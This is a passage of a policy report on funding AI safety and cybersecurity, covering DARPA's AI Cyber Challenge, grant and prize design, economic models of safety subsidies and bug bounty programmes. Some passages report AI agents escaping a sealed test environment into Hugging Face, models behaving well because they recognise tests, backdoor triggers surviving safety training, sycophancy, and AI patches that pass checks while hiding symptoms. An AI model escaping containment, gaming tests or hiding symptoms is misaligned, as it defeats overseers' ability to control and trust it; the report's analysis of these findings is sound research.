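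The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal they had found 37% and repaired 25%. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some accounts put the results at 77% and 61%. The systems also found real flaws nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had repaired 12.

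DARPA put the average cost of the systems in its AI Cyber Challenge at about $152 per task and pointed out that bug bounties can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison makes the systems look too cheap, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost of each successful submission. A submission could be just a verdict on a bug report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Computing cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones DARPA reported, not counting the teams' salaries.

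### What the score rewarded

Team Atlanta won mainly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems both stopped partway through the final, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. The study has many co-authors at Georgia Tech and might be expected to favor the winner's engineering, but the record of points over time supports its account.

To test how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer, a standard tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63. Two simple AI coding agents, given proof of each flaw, correctly repaired 31 and 33. They conclude that a system that only applied such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The finalists also found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, but the score rewarded dependable engineering at least as much as new research.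 This suited DARPA, which wanted tools that work, but a contest meant to produce new ideas would need harder problems.

A more serious weakness is that patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Reviewers who read the simple agents' patches by hand found this in 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some hid the symptom, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another stopped a crash but made an image library produce the wrong colours. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that a later review of 630 AI-written patches found the same problem in 20% to 40% of them. The competitors' accuracy varied widely, from over 80% for Team Atlanta to 23% for the weakest. Checking the simple agents' patches by hand took one person two weeks, which is practical for a study but would be difficult for a contest with thousands of entries.

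### What happened to the tools

DARPA required finalists to release their systems as open-source software. It also set aside $1.4 million for teams that used the systems to fix flaws in important programs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had awarded $830,000. That is $10,000 per flaw, a more realistic price than $152.

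Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that most of the systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that DARPA had set up for the contest and that no longer exists. They present OSS-CRS, a framework for running the systems on ordinary computers. Diecks reports that Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Finding some of a program's flaws does not prove that it is safe, however. In October 2026 governments and companies took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

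Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slow to take up the tools. A researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department on medical devices. The prize funded the tools' development but did not give potential users an incentive to buy them.

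### Picking winners before or after

With a prize, the government does not have to predict who will succeed. DARPA did not need to know in advance whether Team Atlanta's design was better than Theori's, because it could compare their results in the contest. But competitors carry the financial risk. If seven equally good finalists compete for $8.5 million, each can expect about $1.2 million on average, and four of them will get nothing from the final. A company with savings can take that risk, but a university group that must pay salaries first often cannot.

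DARPA paid teams throughout its AI Cyber Challenge, not just at the end. The three final prizes made up $8.5 million of the planned $29.5 million, so most of the money was for earlier stages. DARPA also gave each finalist $85,000 of cloud computing. The challenge was partly a grant programme that used a contest to decide which teams continued.

Grants support people who cannot afford to compete for a prize and lose, and work whose value nobody can measure yet, but they depend on judges choosing well. AISI's judges can tell whether a team is competent and a plan feasible, but choosing between ideas is hard because alignment has little record of which ones have worked. Judges who rely on reputation will tend to miss newcomers, and AISI says that applicants without evidence of past work are less likely to succeed.

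Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* describes how Britain's main public research funder is struggling with heavy volumes of applications, some of them written with AI. The funder plans to interview applicants for riskier awards, let staff reject weak applications early, and test whether AI reviewers would have made the same decisions as human reviewers on past applications. Agreement would show only that AI can reproduce the reviewers' decisions, not whether those decisions were good, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved.

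### Which parts of AI safety a judge could score

DARPA's contest worked because a crash proves that a program has a flaw. A few parts of AI safety have results that are similarly easy to check. Judges can see whether an agent escapes a sealed test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, so they could pay for environments that agents fail to escape. They can count how often an attacker gets a model to explain something it should refuse. They could also score the Stanford training method by running it many times and comparing the outcomes with the predicted distribution.

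Mathematical proof is the cleanest case, since a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof that a piece of code meets its specification. Even here the score can mislead, because the specification may describe the wrong thing. Ammann accepts that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. ARIA's latest call for proposals brings some of the discipline of a contest to a grant programme by funding attackers as well as builders. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software and £2 million to £3 million for a team that tries to break it.

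The hardest questions in alignment are difficult to score. A contest could copy DARPA by planting hidden goals in models and paying whoever found them, which would test whether a detection method works on planted goals. But the systems in DARPA's cyber contest also found real flaws, and the organisers could confirm each one by making the program fail. If a method reported a hidden goal that nobody had planted, judges would have no equally simple way to check the report. A model might also behave well in every test because it recognises the tests, much as a bad patch can pass every automatic check.

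Theory such as Bergemann and Morris's cannot be scored until someone applies it. A prize fund for AI safety would therefore draw researchers towards security and robustness and away from the questions that worry alignment researchers most. Grants are the better tool for those questions, even if the judging is imperfect. The British government announced a £15 million AI challenge prize in its autumn 2026 Budget, but techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the prize will focus first on health care.

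### Company money in public research

OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 average grants. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money does not "influence the existing process" and only allows more of the vetted projects to go ahead. That is believable for the first round, because OpenAI announced its contribution the day before AISI announced the grants, when the assessment must have been largely complete.

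The rules would allow funders more influence in future. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and restrictions on publication vary by funder. AISI advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. A company could use these rules to steer money away from research that embarrasses it, though there is no sign that any has. AISI could remove this risk by pooling companies' money, giving them no say over individual grants and guaranteeing every grantee the right to publish.

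Expert advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant, among the project's expert advisers. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, holds a grant from Schmidt Sciences, one of the funders. AISI says it takes conflicts of interest into account from the first stage. In a field this small, the people who understand a proposal best will often know the applicants, and excluding them all would leave less qualified reviewers.

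In-kind support creates a different kind of dependence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits to the AI Cyber Challenge. A published formula decided the winners, so the donors could not easily gain favourable treatment. But the credits gave teams little reason to work with open models, and only one team used an open model that it had fine-tuned. The free tools the teams built may therefore require paid access to the donors' products.

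Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab involves much larger sums. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £100 million each in credits, access to models and technical support. The lab could therefore get up to two-thirds of its resources from two companies, which would make it awkward for the lab to criticise them. Credits also cost a company less than their face value, so the two are giving up less than £200 million.

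### Whether public money adds to company spending

Public money is wasted if it pays for work that companies would have done anyway. ARIA nearly did this with its Safeguarded AI programme. It had set aside £18 million to train specialised models, but frontier developers improved their general models enough to make that unnecessary. ARIA noticed in time to spend the money on tools instead.

The overlap was larger in cybersecurity. By April 2026, eight months after DARPA's final, Anthropic had a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted access to it, and OpenAI had released a similar tool. Companies would have developed AI that finds software flaws without DARPA. DARPA's money added systems that anyone may use, and repairs to free software whose volunteer maintainers could not have paid for them. Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that its system is far cheaper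 to run than the large developers' products, though the company has a commercial interest in the comparison.

The Alignment Project probably overlaps less. OpenAI says that outside teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans, and economic theory about incentives is a fair example. Developers' grants to outside researchers tend to be smaller and tied to the developers' products. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service, about a twelfth of the average Alignment Project grant. A company that gives to a public fund could also cut its own safety budget by the same amount. OpenAI says it will continue its internal work, but outsiders cannot check how much it spends.

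AISI could get some evidence on this at little cost by checking what happened to the 41 applicants it shortlisted but did not fund. Their proposals were probably close in quality to the weakest of the 60 winners. If most of the 41 found other money and did the research anyway, the grants added less than they seem to have. If most gave up, the grants probably paid for work that would not otherwise have been done.

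## Economic models of safety subsidies

A tax credit or a research grant makes safety work cheaper, but a developer in a race may respond by building more capable models sooner. A 2023 model by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager accounts for this response and shows when a subsidy makes a disaster more likely.

### Splitting compute between safety and performance

In the model, each firm buys computing power, or compute, at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the firm's chance of winning a single prize. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. The equations for two firms are as follows.

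| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Performance of a firm's system | *p* = *B* × (performance compute)^β |
| Safety of the system | *s* = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ *p*^θ |
| Firm 1's chance of winning | *q* = *p*₁ ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂) |
| Chance of no disaster | σ = *s*₁/(1 + *s*₁) × *s*₂/(1 + *s*₂) |
| Firm 1's payoff | σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r* × (all its compute) |

*A* and *B* measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β set how fast results grow with compute, so at ½ a firm must quadruple its compute to double its results. Safety *s* is expressed as odds, so if *s* is 9, the firm has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. The prize is set to 1, and *d* is what a disaster costs the firm itself. The payoff excludes harm to outsiders.

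The most important term is θ, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the firm does more safety work.

The equations have no neat solution, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each firm's spending in response to the other's until neither could gain by changing its own. They checked their findings at many parameter values but did not prove them.

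### What cheaper compute does

If firms are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller, because each firm buys more compute for both purposes. Doubling both amounts multiplies the safety odds by 2^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ exceeds α/β.

In a small numerical example, two identical firms compete for a $100 billion prize, and a disaster would cost each of them $10 billion. A unit of compute costs $1 billion. α and β are ½, θ is 2, and *A* and *B* are chosen so that a firm's safety odds are 30 × √(safety compute) ÷ (performance compute). Each firm then does best to buy about 2.4 units of compute for safety and 5.2 for performance. Its safety odds are about 9 to 1, and the chance that at least one firm causes a disaster is 19.1%.

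| Discount | Chance of disaster | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | Nothing |
| 50% off all compute, both firms | 21.5% | $14.3 billion |
| 50% off all compute, firm A only | 20.0% | $7.1 billion |
| 99% off all compute, firm A only | 18.7% | $371 billion |
| 50% off safety compute only, both firms | 16.8% | $4.4 billion |

When the government halves the price of compute, which costs it $14.3 billion, both firms more than double their safety compute, to 5.4 units, but they also raise performance compute to 8.9 units. The race becomes more dangerous because the extra performance compute adds more risk than the extra safety compute removes.

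The example is pessimistic about θ. In it, keeping the odds steady while performance compute doubles would take four times as much safety compute. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, made early measurements of this relationship in open models, using model size as the measure of scale. The compute needed to defend small text classifiers against adversarial attacks grew as size to the power 0.60, so a model twice as large needed about 1.5 times as much. The exponent was about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for risky stated attitudes.

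If model size is a fair stand-in for performance compute, an exponent below 1 means that cheaper compute lowers the risk. In the example, setting θ to 0.6 and adjusting *A* to keep the starting risk at 19.1% reverses the result, so halving the price of compute for both firms cuts the risk to 17.6%.

Those exponents come from small tests and may be too low for the largest models. Canale shows that if the total burden combines several risks growing at different rates, estimates from small models understate how fast it grows, because the fastest-growing risk dominates only in larger models. The exponents for attitudes and false answers also rose towards 1 among the larger models. The exponent for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was an inconclusive 0.89. A hidden trigger planted in the models survived safety training at four of five model sizes when the trainers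 did not know what it was. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, so nobody yet knows which side of the threshold they fall on.

### Subsidising one developer

A modest subsidy to one firm can make both that firm and its rival less safe because of how the rival responds. In the example, a 50% discount for firm A raises its chance of winning to 56%. Firm B, which still pays the old price, cuts its safety compute from 2.4 units to 2.3 and buys slightly more performance.

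A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. Jensen and colleagues find that as one firm's price approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, provided the firms lose something in a disaster. The favoured firm gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead, and the rival has little reason to race. But a government may never get near this limit. In the example, a 99% discount costs the public nearly four times the value of the prize and lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point. The result also assumes that a better system does not bring a bigger prize. If it did, the leader would have a reason to keep improving performance even without a rival.

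When the subsidy is modest, the best recipient depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. If θ is high, subsidizing the more productive firm is safer than subsidizing the laggard, because a wider gap reduces the competitive pressure on the leader. But in the paper's illustration of that case, where one firm is twice as productive as the other, giving no subsidy was safer than subsidizing either firm. If θ is low and either firm could cause a disaster, subsidizing the laggard is better, because a firm that falls further behind cuts corners on safety.

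An experiment with human players supports the model's prediction about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. People playing a game are a loose guide to how companies with boards and lawyers behave.

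Whether it is better to subsidise the more careful of two AI developers or its rival depends on what makes the first more careful. Suppose it is more careful because it believes safety is expensive, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Subsidising it is then the better choice if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but if their beliefs are closer, subsidising the rival can do more good. If the firm is instead more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, subsidising the rival was safer in many of the cases tested. This is because a reckless firm that falls behind cuts more corners to catch up than a careful one does.

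*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety and suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are "probably much better". The example also supports targeted discounts. The published model has one price for all compute, but discounting only safety compute cuts the risk from 19.1% to 16.8%, for less than a third of the cost of discounting all compute. This assumes the government can tell safety compute from performance compute, a problem the AI tax credit proposals have not solved.

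### When cheaper safety buys more capability

Even a subsidy aimed only at safety loses some of its effect. If the two firms had each kept performance compute at 5.2 units, halving the price of safety compute would have cut the chance of disaster to 15.3%. Instead, each firm raises performance compute to 6.0 units, because safety work now offsets more of the danger. The chance of disaster falls only to 16.8%, so the extra performance compute cancels nearly two-fifths of the reduction.

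When safety knowledge improves, a firm may respond by building a more capable and riskier system. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual examples are seat belts and bicycle helmets. It can cancel a safety improvement completely. Suppose a firm's payoff grows in proportion to its system's capability *C*, and its chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−*C*/*K*), where *K* is the stock of safety knowledge. The firm does best by setting *C* equal to *K*. If researchers double *K*, the firm doubles *C*, and its chance of avoiding disaster stays at 37%. The cancellation is complete here only if the new knowledge allows proportionally more capability at the same risk and nothing else holds capability back.

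The second condition often fails. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of a related model by Trager and four colleagues. In it, a company may already be at a "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Such a company cannot use a safety improvement to increase capability, so the whole improvement reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are reckless, because they are already going as fast as they can. Cautious developers have room to speed up, so a breakthrough may not improve overall safety unless it is large enough to bring them to the boundary.

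In that model, safety research can make the world more dangerous, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

Later work mostly finds that faster racing offsets part of the benefit of safety subsidies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs in a scenario where racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the risk would fall to 63%. In the model, however, the labs raise the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For productivity gains of between 25% and 100%, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a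 forecasting group, so the share canceled is more informative than the level of risk.

Gan's results also suggest that safety spending would reduce risk more if a binding common rule set the labs' pace. Raising every lab's share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 25% would cut the risk from 75% to 54% if the labs kept racing, but to 4% if such a rule were also in place. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which disaster is possible only while capability is ahead of safety. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop capability, both firms may still race at full speed.

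Tsoy offers the main counter-case. In that model of everyday errors, the businesses that use an AI system pay for its mistakes, and nobody chooses how capable to make it, so the savings from a subsidy can't go towards making it more capable. Subsidies raise total safety investment, but who needs to receive them depends on whether the businesses do their own safety training. While they do, extra work by the AI provider just replaces theirs, so the government has to subsidise the businesses. Once they have stopped, only a subsidy to the provider raises the total.

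Regulation can cause similar problems. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak safety rules for companies adapting a general AI model can make the final product less safe, while stronger rules that also cover the model's developer avoid this. Tsoy does not find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference to how the two economic models treat competition, bargaining and the cost of safety. Because the results are so sensitive to these assumptions, there is reason to be cautious about relying on any single economic model.

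### How much to spend

Jones leaves out the race and asks how much a society should pay to lower the risk, given that developers will build advanced AI anyway. His main formula is

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of average consumption. At $10 million a life, *V* is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, which he considers a cautious guess, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so a society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

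Jones's fuller model divides the risk into a part that spending can eliminate and a part it cannot, and assumes diminishing returns to spending. It also assumes that the risk arrives once, after ten years, and that people care only about those alive today. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year until the risk arrives. Jones then changes the assumptions one at a time.

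| Assumption | Baseline | Best spending if lower | Best spending if higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
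| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |
| Future people who count | None | (not applicable) | 29.5% (as many as are alive now) |

Counting future people changes the result most, mainly because Jones makes that change so large. Including one future generation triples the value of the lives at stake. The calculation uses only the product of the risk, the share of it that can be removed and the value of life, so doubling any one of them has the same effect as doubling another.

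Of the model's inputs, people disagree most about the size of the risk. Jones uses 1%, while the median AI researcher in a survey he cites put it at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In his simulations, raising the top of the range for the risk from 2% to 10% lifts average spending from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%. Spending nothing would be justified if the risk were 0.1%, or if spending could remove only 10% of the risk. More effective methods do not always justify more spending, because if they are effective enough, less money is needed.

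The assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk has the weakest support. Nobody has measured how much of the risk a dollar removes, and there may not be enough qualified researchers to use even 1% of GDP. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right amount to spend is. His work gives much stronger support to the claim that current spending is too low than to any particular target.

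His calculation also leaves out the possibility that developers might offset the gain. If they offset 30% of every reduction in risk, about the middle of Gan's range, the removable share would fall from 50% to 35%, and optimal spending would fall from 15.8% of GDP to about 12%. Offsetting on that scale would make safety spending less effective but would not justify withholding it.

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. In the Jensen model, the tax lowers the risk only if θ is above α/β. If the exponents Canale measured hold for frontier models, taxing chips would make a disaster slightly more likely, and the research would have to offset that increase.

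### What the models leave out

Jensen and colleagues' model has one period, one kind of input and a fixed set of competitors. A real subsidy could attract new developers or keep a failing one from leaving the market, which would change the number of companies able to cause a disaster. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, who may pay more for a safer product. Jones leaves out everything that happens inside a company.

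There is some evidence that real developers face the trade-off these models assume. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, acknowledges that safer designs, such as AI that reasons in a form people can read, can perform worse. The company aims to make safe designs perform better, which is sensible, but competitors could use such improvements to go faster.

There is much less evidence on how developers divide their compute. By Arbel's account, OpenAI gave its safety team far less than the 20% of compute it had promised, which fits a model in which competition reduces investment in safety. But this is only one company, and the case does not show how any company responds when safety gets cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on the long-term effects of leading developers' voluntary safety measures.

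Developers may not weigh costs as neatly as they do in the equations. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the usefulness a company gives up is only one influence on whether it adopts a safety measure, and may not be the main one. Internal politics also matter, so a subsidy might not get even a cheap measure adopted if nobody in the company champions it, and would be unnecessary for a measure that the leadership already wants.

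A government could test for offsetting by requiring every developer that claims a safety credit to report how much compute it uses for safety and for capability research, including for the few years before the credit began. If capability research sped up at the companies that gained most from the credit, that would be the first direct sign of offsetting outside economic models.

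## Bug bounties for software

Bug bounties reward people for finding unknown flaws, whereas grants, prizes and tax credits mostly pay for work on problems already identified. Software companies have offered bounties since 1995, long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 2026 several owners cut or closed their bounty programmes because AI had made it easy first to write reports and then to find real flaws.

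### From Netscape to the Pentagon

On October 10, 1995, Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of Navigator 2.0, an early web browser. The first person to report a bug would get a prize that depended on the bug's importance, according to *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995), a news report from the next day. According to *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, Fisher's history of bug bounties, the idea took off only nine years later, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched its own programme. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta now run bounties too. Other organisations use a platform such as HackerOne, which has recruited bug hunters and handled payments for its customers since December 2013. Those payments had reached $100 million by May 2020.

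In March 2016 the US Defense Department announced its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, a trial on some of its websites. According to a Department of Defense document, HackerOne recruited 1,410 participants, and the first report arrived 13 minutes after the start. Participants sent 1,189 reports, and 138 of them (12%) described real flaws that nobody else had reported. Ash Carter, then Defense Secretary, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations* that just over 250 people had sent in at least one report and that the department had fixed all 138 flaws within about a month of the trial's end.

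The trial cost $150,000, or about $1,090 for each valid flaw, and about half of the total went to the hunters. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* lists costing less than other methods among the goals the trial met. That is plausible, but a fair test would have also hired a security firm to search the same websites.

### How a bounty works

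The software's owner first publishes rules, including a scope that names the systems hunters may test and the kinds of flaw that count. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why reviewers reject reports, describes four stages that follow: a hunter submits a report, reviewers check it, the owner fixes the flaw, and the owner pays the hunter. A report that is wrong, out of scope or trivial earns nothing.

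The reward depends mainly on severity, meaning how much damage an attacker could do with the flaw. Until July 2026 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, paid $617 to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw and from $20,000 to over $30,000 for a critical one. Google also weighs the importance of the system at risk, and its reviewers can raise or lower the payment based on the quality of the report. Owners usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. This encourages hunters to report quickly, but two people may do the same work for one reward. Hunters who earn nothing bear their own costs, as in a prize contest.

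Checking reports is called triage, and it takes skilled people. They have to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could use it, and look for earlier reports of the same flaw.

Disclosure rules require the hunter to keep the flaw secret until the owner has fixed it or an agreed period has passed. In return, the owner offers safe harbour. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder means to help, so the owner gives permission to test the systems in scope and promises not to sue anyone who follows the rules. The promise binds only the owner, so a hunter who strays into a supplier's network may have no protection.

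### What bounties cost and who earns them

In the best-known comparison of costs, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that Google spent about $580,000 over three years on 501 bounties for its Chrome browser, while Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. The average was about $1,160 per flaw for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities patched in Chrome during that period and 24% of those patched in Firefox.

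Network Computing reports that a study of the Chrome and Firefox bug bounties compared them with hiring a security employee, who would cost about $500 a day. Chrome's rewards came to $485 a day and Firefox's to $658, so each programme cost roughly as much as one more employee. That employee would have had to find 167 flaws a year to match the outside researchers who reported flaws in Chrome. But the comparison leaves out the cost of having staff read the reports, including the worthless ones. At the Pentagon, rewards made up only half the cost of the bounty programme.

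Most hunters earn little. Finifter and colleagues found that, among people who had received any reward, the most common number of rewards was one, and that hunting rarely paid as well as a full-time job. A few hunters find many flaws. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, a 2018 study of a platform for website flaws, found that the most productive hunter had disclosed over 23,000 flaws of a single type, while 19% of hunters had disclosed only one. The number of reports would probably fall sharply if the top few hunters left.

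Software owners nevertheless need many hunters. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 HackerOne programmes and found that the number of flaws discovered grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so doubling the hunters slightly more than doubled the flaws. Each hunter brings particular skills and soon uses them up on any one program. If *k* is the number of flaws a hunter has found in a programme, the total reward grows as *k*^1.40, but the probability of finding that many falls as *k*^−1.85, so the expected payoff, their product, shrinks as *k*^−0.45. Across all programmes together, the same calculation gives a payoff that rises as *k*^0.19, so hunters have reason to move on to other programmes.

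Bug bounty programmes tend to yield fewer rewarded flaws as they age. The typical weekly number declined as time to the power −0.4, so week 10 brought about 40% as many as week 1, and week 100 about 16%. Some of the hunters had left for newer programmes, since existing ones received fewer reports in months when others launched. A fall in reports therefore doesn't show that the software has become safe.

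### Paying more, and competing with secret buyers

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after, using 957 flaws reported by 487 hunters. The monthly number of flaws rose by 37%, though the study could not clearly separate that rise from other changes over time. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose more sharply, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards showed no significant change.

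The price elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of flaws divided by the percentage rise in the average payment, was 1.34 for exceptional reports (plausible range 0.36 to 5.39) but only 0.24 for flaws of high or critical severity. The average payment for these severe flaws rose from $2,292 to $7,558 and their number from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, so Google's monthly spending on them rose from about $22,600 to $115,900. Even if the whole increase came from the higher pay, each additional severe flaw cost about $17,000, because Google also paid the new rate for flaws that people would have reported anyway. That could still be much less than the cost of a serious breach.

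The number of newcomers did not rise, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some may have left other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

An owner also competes with buyers who want to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. In 2026 a small security company, Bynario, found a way to take full control of a Mac. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, says the method was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple offers up to $2 million for the methods behind the most sophisticated attacks, and bonuses can raise that above $5 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Few owners could match such sums. Maillart and colleagues recommend competing on convenience instead of on price, because a hunter who expects a long wait and an uncertain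 payment has more reason to sell elsewhere.

AI may reduce the value of a secret software flaw. If several people find the same flaw within weeks, a buyer has little time to use it. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools".

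### The withdrawals of 2026

The first well-known programme to close belonged to curl, a free data-transfer program built into many other products. It had offered bounties through HackerOne since April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*, 2026) that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a real vulnerability. His announcement, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), set January 31 as the programme's last day. He hoped people would stop sending badly researched reports if nobody paid for them.

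The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions on March 27. Node.js, which runs web applications, relied on the programme's money and could no longer pay bounties, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Nextcloud, whose software stores and shares files, also suspended payments and blamed invalid AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

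Intel's withdrawal in September is harder to interpret. Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* reported that the company had suspended a programme paying up to $100,000 per flaw and opened one that pays nothing. Phoronix guessed that AI-generated reports were a factor, but Intel gave no reason. As recently as January, Intel had said it was considering better rewards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. Intel's *Bug Bounty Program* credits the suspended programme with 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities that the company addressed in 2020.

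Google said it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the code of its open-source products, such as the programming language Go, from October 1 because it was receiving more automated submissions, most of them invalid. It continued to accept reports about its software supply chain, the systems through which the code reaches users. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that Google promised an update in early 2027 and may still accept some reports of code flaws through its cloud programme.

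### Invalid reports and real flaws

These withdrawals had two causes, which curl's records help separate. Stenberg says reports doubled in 2025. According to his post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate by April 2026, and 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. The table scales these figures to a baseline of 100 reports in 2024.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
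|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | About 15 | About 85 |
| 2025 | 200 | Fewer than 10 | More than 190 |
| Spring 2026 | 400 | About 60 | About 340 |

In 2025 the curl team did twice as much checking but found fewer real vulnerabilities. In 2026 it found several times as many as before, and a larger share of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing. Stenberg says invented flaws are no longer a problem, but by May he was receiving more than one report a day and his wife had voiced concern about his working hours, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026).

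It is hard to judge whether ending payments led to the better reports, because several platforms noticed a sudden change in February 2026, when more capable AI models came out (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). HackerOne also saw better AI-assisted reports that spring, although most of its customers kept paying. Its submissions rose by 76% in the year to March while the valid share stayed at 25%, so valid and invalid reports both rose by about 76% (Financial Times, 2026, *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*).

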